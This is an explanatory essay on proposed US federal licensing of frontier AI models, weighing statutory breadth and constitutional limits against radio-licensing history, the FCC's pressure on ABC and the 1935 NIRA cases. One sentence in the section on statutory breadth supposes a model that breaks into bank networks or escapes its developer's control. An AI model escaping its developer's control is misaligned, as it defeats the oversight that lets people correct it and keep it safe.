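# Federal licensing of frontier AI: broad statutory powers, how they were used in the past, and their constitutional limits

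## What a federal licence for frontier AI is and what the Constitution asks of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still largely decide for themselves when to train and release new ones.

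A federal licence would move that decision to the government. A licensing power is legal authority to forbid an activity unless the government has permitted it. Many already exist in the United States. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The dispute over whether Congress should create such a power for AI is partly about how dangerous the models are and partly about how far to trust the officials in charge. Long-established constitutional rules govern whether Congress may create it and how loosely it may word the statute.

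### Licensing, blocking and disclosure

Under a licensing requirement, a developer must give an agency evidence of safety and cannot proceed until the agency approves, even if the agency simply fails to act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this "approval regulation" and considers three points at which the government could require permission: before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights, or before it opens an online interface to customers. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run a copy. An online interface lets customers use the model without holding the weights. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, adds an earlier point of control, over the specialised chips.

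Unlike a licensing requirement, a blocking power lets a developer proceed until an official orders it to stop. The government therefore has to notice the danger and assemble the case, and any delay leaves the model in use. The FRONTIER Act contains such a power. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Blocking places a lighter burden than licensing on the many models that turn out to be harmless. But it works poorly for published weights, which anyone can copy and redistribute, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. A stop order issued even a day later would bind the developer but would not remove copies already made.

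Disclosure and audit duties leave the company to decide whether to release a model. The developer must tell the public or the government how it manages risk, report accidents, and perhaps let outsiders check its work. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws of this type. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what the periodic reports under these laws might contain. An official who reads an alarming report can penalise a false statement in it but, without some further power, cannot keep the model off the market.

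A requirement is a licence if a company may not proceed while the government stays silent, and lighter requirements can grow into licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. An audit also becomes a licence if a statute forbids release without a passing grade.

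### Where federal law stands

As of December 2026, no federal statute creates a general licence for frontier models. In a memorandum written during the Biden administration, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed existing powers and found several, such as export controls, that could do part of the job, but its short answer to whether they could support a full licensing regime was "no". Mark and Scher reached the same conclusion in September 2025. They found that some agencies can regulate particular uses of AI, such as in aircraft or medical devices, but that none has authority over the capabilities of the models themselves.

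The executive branch has come close to licensing without a statute. In May 2026 the White House was considering requiring government clearance before AI models are released, which one of its economic advisers compared to drug review, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. A June executive order instead set up a voluntary evaluation process, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, notes that the order's text disclaims any licensing regime. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

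The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's framework for frontier developers is voluntary "in name only". If this is right, it matters legally, because a company that yields to a request may have no order to challenge in court. Bills in Congress would put the matter into statute, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, that it was still unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take.

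### How power reaches an official

Federal officials have only the powers that the Constitution or a statute gives them. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and every federal statute must rest on one of them. Congress then writes a statute that sets out what an agency or the President may do. An agency usually writes rules that bind a whole class of companies, then issues orders that bind a single company. A company harmed by an order can sue to have a court review it. The President gets some powers directly from the Constitution, chiefly in war and foreign affairs, but a peacetime licence for a domestic industry needs an act of Congress.

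The FRONTIER Act follows this chain closely. It invokes interstate and foreign commerce in its opening line, creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and directs that official to make rules through the ordinary public procedure.

That procedure is slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version up to 90 more. A complex rule may need 180 days of comment, which brings the possible total to 360 days, not including drafting. Congress can shorten or waive the process. An agency can sometimes skip it too, for example when a rule concerns military or foreign affairs or when the agency shows good cause for haste. An order against a single company may need no new rule, as with the export-control order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos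 5.

### What a court asks

*May Congress regulate frontier AI at all?* Congress usually regulates economic activity under the commerce power, its authority over trade among the states and with foreign nations. Selling access to a model across state lines is commerce on any reading. A model that a company trains and uses only internally is a less obvious case. It matters because Charnock and colleagues report that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. Drafters therefore write the connection to commerce into their definitions.

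*Did Congress give this official this power, and with enough guidance?* Congress may have granted less power than the official claims to have, or more than it is allowed to give away.

When a statute is unclear, judges now interpret it themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The major questions doctrine is stricter still. It requires an agency or President claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The doctrine's standing is contested. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that AI licensing would trigger the doctrine, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

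Congress delegates when it gives an agency or the President power to make binding decisions. The nondelegation doctrine guards against delegating too much by forbidding Congress to hand over legislative power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court majority asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The wider the power, the more guidance the justices expect. They have seldom found that a statute violates the doctrine, and a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls it "remarkably lax". A related rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, bars Congress from letting private parties govern, which matters for any AI law that relies on outside auditors. Private bodies may still advise an agency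 that supervises them and keeps the final say. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the example of coal producers who proposed prices to a federal commission.

Courts strike down agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", even when the agency has clear authority to act. An action is arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, weighed factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. An AI regulator would therefore have to justify its choice of tests and passing scores.

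*Does the use of the power violate a right?* The right most likely to matter is freedom of speech. A prior restraint is a government order or permit rule that stops speech before it occurs, and courts presume it to be unconstitutional. Courts can still uphold a permit system for speech if it has safeguards. Mark and Scher list these as clear standards for approval or denial, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The test a court applies also depends on whether the rule singles out what someone communicates. If it does, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. If the rule is content-neutral, the government faces an easier test and must show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest.

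All of this assumes that training or releasing a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has not settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms but probably not weights. Their forecast deserves some caution because the publisher's page for the paper, since retitled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes it as a starting point for future work on a subject outside the publishing team's expertise.

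Companies also have a right to due process, so the government must give them notice and a fair chance to be heard before it takes away something the law entitles them to. Mark and Scher discuss this right under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. A claim against a federal licence would rest on the matching clause of the Fifth Amendment. They consider the risk small, provided Congress spells out what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

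### Measuring the breadth of a statute

The breadth of a statute is how much it leaves officials to decide. It depends on what triggers the power, what officials may order, who decides, for how long, and who reviews the decision. Breadth is different from severity. A flat ban on training any model with more than 10^26 operations would be extremely severe, but it would leave officials almost nothing to decide.

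Suppose Congress passed this:

> The Secretary of Commerce may take such action as the Secretary considers necessary to protect the public from dangerous artificial intelligence. The Secretary's determinations under this Act are final.

Or suppose it passed this instead:

> The Secretary of Commerce may order a developer to withhold a model from release for up to 60 days if the model was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and the National Institute of Standards and Technology finds, by testing, that it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The Secretary shall give written reasons. The developer may challenge the order in a federal court of appeals, which shall rule within 20 days. The Secretary shall bear the burden of proof.

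| | Broad statute | Narrow statute |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | The Secretary's view that some AI is "dangerous" | A test result on one named danger, for models above a fixed size |
| What may the official order? | Anything the Secretary considers necessary | A delay in releasing one model |
| Who decides? | The Secretary alone | The Secretary, but only after a finding by a technical agency inside the Commerce Department |
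| For how long? | No limit | 60 days |
| Who reviews? | Nobody, on its face | A federal court, within 20 days |

Under the broad statute, the Secretary could try to set up a licence, a blocking power or a reporting duty, and switch between them without going back to Congress, but each attempt would face a different obstacle. An industry-wide licence would run into the major questions doctrine, since the text never mentions licences and a judge may well doubt that Congress settled so large a matter with the words "such action". Language broad enough to cover nearly everything may be too vague to authorize a measure that large. A nondelegation challenge would be stronger than usual, because the statute states a policy but sets hardly any limits. If releasing a model counts as speech, the lack of standards, deadlines and court review would be hard to defend. Judges would probably also resist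 reading the word "final" to bar constitutional claims.

The narrow statute would fare much better in court but could easily fail at its purpose. It does not cover a model that breaks into bank networks or one that escapes its developer's control. It may also miss models that pose the danger it names. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms will let developers build highly capable models below any fixed threshold.

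Congress has written narrow limits into statutes that delegate large economic powers. One trade law that the Chief Justice cites in *Learning Resources* permits a temporary import surcharge of at most 15 percent, for at most 150 days. A tariff is easy to cap because it is a percentage, but nobody has an equally simple unit for the danger of an AI model.

Drafters like broad statutory powers because agencies can update a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute, and usually know the technology better. If Congress wrote a list of dangers into a statute today, it might leave out one that becomes important a year later.

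Critics fear that an official with loosely defined approval power will use it to punish companies the administration dislikes. The Cato Institute thinks this risk is especially high for a product that people use to create speech. Critics also object that a company that cannot tell where the law's requirements end will do more than it has to, or stay quiet to keep an official's goodwill.

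## Broadcast licences granted in the "public interest"

Congress has written both a narrow and a broad licensing statute for radio. The narrow one required officials to license anyone who qualified, and by 1926 stations were interfering with each other's signals. Congress then told a new commission to grant the licences that would serve the "public interest". Within five years the commission was taking stations off the air because of what people said on them.

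### A licence that officials could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Most of the Act (reprinted in Lewis, *Radio Laws of the United States*, 1931) consists of technical rules that Congress wrote itself. It reserved a band of wavelengths for the government, for example, and required stations to fall silent when a ship sent a distress call. Congress had wireless telegraphy in mind, because broadcasting to the public hardly existed yet.

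In 1921 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, refused a new licence to Intercity Radio, a telegraph company in New York, because he could not find it a wavelength free of interference. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the company in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923). Hoover could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference, but he had to assign one and issue the licence. The judges relied partly on a House committee report that compared radio licences to the papers the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships, a comparison that made a radio licence little more than a registration.

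In December 1925 Zenith Radio Corporation broadcast outside the hours and wavelength its licence allowed, and the government prosecuted. Hoover's department had allowed its Illinois station two hours a week on one wavelength, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. A federal trial judge in Illinois found for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), holding that Congress had given the Secretary no power to add rules of his own. The judge also asked what standard Congress had set to control the Secretary's choice if the Act did let him divide time between Zenith and General Electric. He did not have to answer, because he read the Act narrowly, partly to avoid this constitutional problem and partly because courts do not read criminal statutes broadly. Two years later the Supreme Court addressed the same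 concern with the modern "intelligible principle" test.

The Attorney General then advised that the Secretary could not assign channels, fix hours, limit a station's power or set an end date for a licence. Applicants still got licences because nobody could turn them down, and new stations competed for the best channels. Some owners began claiming wavelengths as their property.

An AI statute that only required developers to register could fail in the same way. If officials later attached conditions to the registrations, a developer could make Zenith's argument and, today, also invoke the major questions doctrine.

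### The 1927 standard

Congress passed a stopgap in December 1926 that limited new broadcasting licences to 90 days and made applicants waive any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act followed in February 1927.

The new Act's powers were fairly narrow by most measures of breadth. A broadcasting licence lasted at most three years. The Federal Radio Commission had five members, no more than three of them from one party, to keep it somewhat independent of the President. It had to offer a hearing before refusing an application, and the applicant could appeal to the court in Washington. An order revoking a licence took effect only after thirty days' notice, and a station could suspend the order by asking for a hearing. Section 29 denied the commission any "power of censorship".

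But Congress left the test for granting a licence almost entirely open. The commission was to grant one if doing so would serve "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase the Act did not define. In 1930 Congress also narrowed the court's review on appeal. The court could still correct errors of law, but it now had to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the standard, which is still in force.

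The first important test involved John R. Brinkley, a doctor who ran a "medical question box" on his Kansas station, KFKB, reading out listeners' letters about their ailments and prescribing remedies for people he had never examined. The commission refused to renew his licence, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1931. Its opinion, which Kahn (1984) reprinted in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, treated censorship as something that happens before a broadcast, so weighing Brinkley's past conduct at renewal was "not censorship" because no official had screened his programmes in advance. Kahn points out that the judges did not address the rest of section 29, which also forbade any condition that would interfere with free speech by radio.

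Almost two years later the same court went further in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (1932). Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, ran a station that broadcast about 23 hours a week. He attacked judges, the bar association, the board of health and the Catholic Church, and courts had twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice through his broadcasts. He once announced that he would expose an unnamed prominent man unless somebody contributed a hundred dollars, and several people paid. An examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewing the licence, but the commission refused. The court upheld the refusal, reasoning that Shuler could go on saying what he liked and answer for it afterwards, but had no right to say it over a licensed station.

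Neither case involved radio interference. Brinkley's is still a good argument for a broad statute. Anyone drafting a radio law in 1927 probably wouldn't have listed prescribing medicine by mail and over the radio among the dangers, and the loose standard let the commission stop it. Shuler's case shows the drawback, since the same wording also covered his attacks on public officials.

An AI regulator could borrow the court's 1932 reasoning by letting a developer release its first model freely, then refusing permission for the next one because of the first model's output. A modern court might not accept this, because the Supreme Court developed most of its present free speech doctrine after that decision.

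### Scarcity, and whether it carries over to AI

The Supreme Court considered the "public interest" standard in *NBC v. United States* (1943), after the FCC announced that it would refuse licences to stations whose contracts gave the national networks too much control over them. The Court held that the standard was not so vague as to hand legislative power to the commission, and that refusing a licence over network contracts did not deny anyone free speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion drew the standard's meaning from its context, including the nature of radio and the service a station could give. He added that Congress had not authorized the commission to choose among applicants by their political views, and that a statute allowing this would raise a very different question.

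*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) was about what licensed stations had to air. In 1964 a small Pennsylvania station broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent. It reasoned that many more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, and that a frequency is useless if two nearby stations use it at once. The government therefore had to choose who could broadcast, and could require the stations it licensed to share their airtime. The Court added that it might reconsider if experience showed that such duties made broadcasters say less.

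This argument does not fit AI models, because two companies can release models on the same day without interfering with each other. If no licence were required, users would have more models to choose from, whereas in radio the result was noise.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a scarce broadcast frequency is computing hardware. Few companies can afford the chips and electricity to train a frontier model, and a supporter of licensing might argue that those few owe the public something in return. Florida made a similar argument about newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), defending a right-of-reply law on the ground that most cities had only one paper left. The Supreme Court ruled that high costs and few owners did not justify the law. The Court also declined to extend the scarcity argument to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997. Even if a court accepted a chip shortage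 as a kind of scarcity, that would support a rule for allocating chips, but not obviously a test of what a finished model can do.

A court could uphold an AI licence without relying on *Red Lion*. It would apply the ordinary free speech rules, if releasing a model counts as speech at all, and the government would have to justify the licence by the danger it prevents, as it does with medicines.

Drafters may find *NBC*'s delegation holding more useful, and the Court has never overruled it. But lower courts have begun to read "public interest" more narrowly. In May 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down an FCC rule that made stations report the make-up of their workforce. Hearn reports in *Court Tosses Biden-Era FCC Rules on Broadcaster Employment Data* that the judges said the FCC must tie its "public interest" power to a separate grant of authority elsewhere in its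 statutes. Brendan Carr, a Republican who had dissented from the rule before becoming FCC chair, welcomed the ruling.

### The fairness doctrine and the Washington Post stations

The *Red Lion* opinion does not include the history behind Cook's complaint. The complaint rested on the fairness doctrine, a 1949 FCC policy that required stations to cover controversial issues and give opposing views a fair chance. From 1963, a station that sold time to one side had to give the other side free time if that side could not find a sponsor. In the early 1960s, conservative preachers were buying time on hundreds of small stations to attack the Kennedy administration.

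In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976), Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported that the Democratic National Committee organised the monitoring of these programmes and helped people to demand reply time, first under Kennedy and then during Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign. It had also subsidised Cook's book on Goldwater. Bill Ruder, who had served in Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until carrying on became too expensive. A small station earned a modest fee from a preacher's half hour, but a single fairness complaint could cost it a lawyer's bill and a free half hour for the other side. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, having concluded that it discouraged stations from covering controversy.

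Under Richard Nixon, the pressure came at licence renewal. In September 1972 the White House taping system recorded Nixon predicting that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have "damnable" problems when its television licences came up for renewal. Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both licences, but Katharine Graham, its publisher, recalled in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that the defence cost more than a million dollars and that the company's share price fell by more than half. The tapes are better evidence of what Nixon wanted than of who arranged the challenges. The system made such uncertainty possible because any citizen could challenge a renewal, and a challenge could harm the company without any action by the FCC.

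### The FCC and ABC, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC, made remarks on air after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. FCC chairman Brendan Carr responded, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and said there would be more work for the FCC if the companies did not act on Kimmel. Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr's War On ABC* (2026) quotes Carr's response from a later court opinion. ABC took Kimmel off the air for a week. It had no FCC decision to appeal because the agency had not issued an order.

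The FCC turned this pressure into a legal order the following spring. On 27 April 2026 President Trump attacked a Kimmel skit about the First Lady. The next day FCC staff ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within a month, although none would normally have to renew before 2028. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reports that the official reason was an investigation into whether diversity programmes at Disney, ABC's parent company, amounted to illegal discrimination. FCC rules allow an early renewal when the agency considers it essential to an investigation.

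The stations applied for renewal under protest. TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'* quotes a letter in which the New York station said that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in over five decades, and that Disney had already produced more than 11,000 pages of documents for the investigation. In July ABC declined to broadcast an address by Trump from the White House. Bleeding Cool's *Disney/ABC Skipping Trump Speech Will Impact FCC License Review* (2026) reports that Carr said he expected that decision to come up in the renewal proceeding too.

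Disney sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction, which stops the renewal proceedings while the case continues. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), the FCC had argued that the suit was premature because the agency had not refused any renewal. AliKhan disagreed, holding that opening the review to punish speech was itself unlawful and that the possible penalty was severe enough to frighten a broadcaster of ordinary firmness.

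Her finding on motive rested largely on officials' public statements. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. The government's lawyer also weakened the diversity explanation at a hearing in October by conceding that the FCC could have subpoenaed the missing information or fined Disney. Only 17 days after announcing the reviews, the FCC had told Disney that its answers were inadequate.

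ABC had changed its programmes in the meantime. *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped hosting political candidates. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, who went on to win a Senate seat in Texas, appeared on YouTube instead of television. ABC's lawyers said the network had streamed Trump's July address online only because of the pressure. ABC had a reason to describe a chilling effect, since it was suing over one, but anyone can verify the change in *The View*'s guests.

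The injunction covers only the early renewals. AliKhan refused a wider order against threats because ABC had not specified what the FCC might do next, and the agency may continue its other investigations (Laughing Place, *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*). Carr has said the FCC will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). His other tools in the meantime include a revived policy against "news distortion", the possible use of equal-time rules against talk shows, and an order that networks give political parties discounted advertising rates, according to UA.News' *US TV regulator chief Carr vows to keep pressuring broadcasters*.

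### Why a threat can be enough

Suppose a broadcaster owns stations worth $4 billion and puts the chance of losing their licences at 1 percent. Its expected loss from the threat is $40 million, while cancelling an interview costs it almost nothing. An official who wants the interview cancelled therefore does not need a strong case for taking away the licences, or even an intention to try.

A vague standard adds to the effect because the owner cannot tell which decisions will count against it. Disney told the court that it could "only guess" whether a future editorial choice would bring retaliation (Tayloe, 2026, *Disney Asks Federal Court to Block FCC Early Renewal Proceeding*). Many companies also need the agency's goodwill for other reasons. TV Tech reports that Verizon, Paramount and AT&T were among those that agreed to give up diversity programmes to get mergers approved. Such companies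 seldom sue, and Disney waited eleven months after Kimmel's suspension before doing so.

The Supreme Court addressed this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated insurance violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment, even though some of the insurance violations were real. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use her legal powers to threaten a company into punishing or suppressing somebody's speech. Judges consider the whole exchange, including the official's power over the company, how she worded the demand and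 how the company understood it.

That last point matters for licensing agencies because they can nearly always find a real violation somewhere. Carr's remarks in September 2025 closely fit the pattern of *Vullo*, since he named a speaker he wanted companies to act against and mentioned what the FCC might do if they didn't.

The protection has gaps. A plaintiff has to prove the threat, and while AliKhan could rely on television interviews and social media posts, another judge might have only two conflicting memories of a phone call. Damages are also hard to get. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the claim against Vullo herself because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. And *Vullo* protects only speech. If an official used an AI licence to make a developer change how its model answers political questions, the developer would have a good argument. It might also have one if the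 official wanted it to drop a lawsuit over government contracts, since suing is also protected. But *Vullo* would help little if the official wanted a lower price for the government or a data centre in a particular state.

### What the standard's defenders can say

Radio interference was a real problem, and the 1912 Act had left officials powerless to stop it. Congress could not have set every station's wavelength by statute, and the technology was changing too fast for it to try, so someone else needed discretion to assign wavelengths.

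Officials have also rarely used the harshest power. Kahn found that the FCC had seldom refused a renewal over programming, and that when it did, it usually had another ground, such as the owner lying to the commission. When these cases reached the courts, judges tended to rely on the lie. Kahn even thought the agency "timid". By this account, officials mostly reserved the broad standard for people like Brinkley, and the statute's hearings and appeals worked as intended, since ABC still has its licences.

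The small number of refusals can make the FCC look more restrained than it was, because an agency whose threats work has little need to refuse licences. Kahn describes "regulation by raised eyebrow", in which a commissioner's speech or a proposed rule was enough to change what stations aired, but concedes that the effect of such methods is hard to measure. A count of refusals also leaves out the Post's stations, since both kept their licences.

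Preventing interference did not require a public interest test. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the government could have sold frequencies as property and left the courts to handle interference as they handle trespass on land. Less radically, Congress could have let the commission assign channels, hours and power levels but given it no authority over programming, because engineers can measure interference without knowing what a station broadcasts.

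That line is harder to draw for AI. To find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to ask it and read the answer. From its first day, a licensing agency would therefore be judging what models write. Unless Congress specified which kinds of answers count as dangerous, the agency would decide.

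## The National Industrial Recovery Act and the limits on what Congress may regulate and delegate

The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for leaving federal officials too much to decide. Both rulings came in 1935 and concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress had passed in June 1933 to pull the country out of the Depression. One of them, about a poultry business in Brooklyn, also held that parts of the recovery programme went beyond Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. The Court soon abandoned that view of the commerce power, but it still cites the case on delegation.

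### A licence for any business

The Act let a trade association write a "code of fair competition" for its industry and submit it to the President. Once he approved it, the code bound every firm in the industry, including those outside the association. Each day of a violation was a separate crime with a fine of up to $500. The President could change a code before approving it, or write one himself if an industry had none. By 1935 more than 500 industries had codes. Firms that followed them were exempt from the antitrust laws, which ordinarily forbid competitors to agree on prices and output.

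Section 4(b) went further by letting the President require federal licences in any industry where he found "destructive wage or price cutting" or other activity contrary to the Act's policy. Anyone who did business in that industry without a licence after a date he announced faced up to six months in prison.

Congress limited this power. It expired after one year, while the rest of the programme was to last two. The President had to hold a hearing before imposing licences and before revoking one, and a revocation was final only "if in accordance with law", which left some room for a court to review it. But the President could invoke the power in response to almost anything that seemed to hold back recovery, and apart from some protections for workers, the Act said little about what a licence could require.

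Roosevelt never used section 4(b), and it lapsed in June 1934 before any court ruled on it. It would probably have failed a court challenge, since it relied on the same list of purposes that the Supreme Court later found inadequate for the codes.

### The oil ban

A much narrower part of the Act reached the Court first. Section 9(c) let the President ban the shipment across state lines of oil that producers had pumped in excess of state quotas. Although Congress had specified the product, the forbidden act and the maximum penalty, the Court struck the provision down 8–1 in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, decided in January 1935, because Congress had not told the President when to impose the ban or required him to find any particular fact first. Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented because he thought the statute limited the President's discretion enough, since the President could choose whether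 to impose the ban but not what it would contain.

Congress could have fixed the problem with one sentence, such as one telling the President to act when the price of crude fell below a stated level. An AI statute would have the same gap if it defined a stop order and the models it covered but said only that an official "may" issue one, without saying when. Today's Court would probably look for the missing standard in the statute's purposes before striking the statute down.

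The case also showed how hard the codes had become to track. Government lawyers discovered that an executive order had accidentally deleted the oil-code provision they had been enforcing, and nobody had noticed for about a year. Later in 1935, Congress created the *Federal Register*, a daily public record of rules and orders.

### The Schechter brothers

Joseph, Martin, Alex and Aaron Schechter ran wholesale slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. They bought live chickens, mostly from dealers in New York, and sold them to local butchers and shops. The Live Poultry Code, which Roosevelt approved in April 1934, set a 40-hour week and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour for businesses like theirs. It also required "straight killing", meaning that retailers had to take the chickens in a coop as they came instead of picking out the best. An industry committee helped run the code at the firms' expense.

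A jury convicted the brothers on 18 counts of violating the code and one of conspiracy. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), ten of the counts were for letting customers choose their chickens. Two concerned wages and hours. The others included false or missing price reports, sales of uninspected birds, and the sale of one unfit chicken. An appeals court reversed the convictions on the wage and hour counts, and on 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the rest.

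Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Act never defined "fair competition". The older legal term "unfair competition" chiefly meant passing off one's goods as a rival's. A code, however, could contain anything that might serve the Act's purposes, which ranged from reducing unemployment to conserving natural resources. The President had to find that the trade association was representative and that the code would not promote monopoly, but he could then approve almost any rule he liked. Hughes called this discretion "virtually unfettered".

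The government pointed out that the Court had accepted an equally vague phrase in the Radio Act. Hughes replied that "public interest" had a more definite meaning there, because Congress was regulating one industry and a limited number of frequencies, and had created a commission that had to hold hearings and consider evidence. A frontier AI licensing law would resemble the Radio Act in covering a few companies and one kind of product. It would resemble the Act less if models came to do much of the work in law, medicine and banking, because conditions on a model would then govern those industries too.

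Cardozo, who had defended the oil ban, called the codes "delegation running riot". He would have let the President investigate and forbid harmful business practices, even on a trade association's advice, because the Federal Trade Commission already did something similar. He objected that a code could also include whatever might be good for the industry. On this reasoning, Congress could tell an agency to find and prevent the ways in which models help people build weapons, but not to write whatever rules would make AI develop well.

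The government also stressed how severe the Depression was, but Hughes answered that "extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power." Supporters of AI licensing who argue from the risk of catastrophe should expect the same answer. A grave danger can help justify a restriction that Congress already has the power to impose, but it does not give Congress new power.

The Court also held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to the brothers' wages and local sales. About 96 percent of New York's live poultry came from other states, but Hughes reasoned that the interstate trade ended once the birds reached a Brooklyn slaughterhouse, and that the brothers' wages and sales affected it only "indirectly". The government had argued that low wages led to low prices, which then upset the wider market. Hughes objected that the same argument would let Congress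 regulate a local firm's rent or advertising.

### Delegation after 1935

The Court already had its modern test for delegation when it decided these cases. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), an importer challenged a tariff on barium dioxide. Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound and let the President change it by no more than half, to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. The Court upheld the statute because it gave the President an "intelligible principle" to follow, which in that case was close to a formula.

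The Court also accepted later statutes that gave much less guidance. In 1944 it upheld wartime price controls that had to be "generally fair and equitable". In 2001 it upheld a law telling the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Court has not used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down a statute since 1935, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court upholds agency power*.

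It came closest in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General decide how the requirement would apply to people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the statute 5–3, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh not taking part. But The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* points out that only four justices endorsed the intelligible principle test. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would be willing to reconsider the test.

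Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and proposed a stricter test under which Congress would have to make the policy decisions itself. Congress could still let officials fill in details, or make a rule take effect once an official found a certain fact. It could also give the executive more freedom in areas where the Constitution already gives the President some power, such as foreign affairs.

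The expected change did not come in 2025, when the Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies have to pay into it, and the FCC decides how much. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax without setting a rate or a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts and Kavanaugh, rejected the argument that Congress had to set a number. She reasoned that a cap of $5 trillion would meet that requirement without restraining anyone, whereas this statute required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for programmes that Congress had described in some detail.

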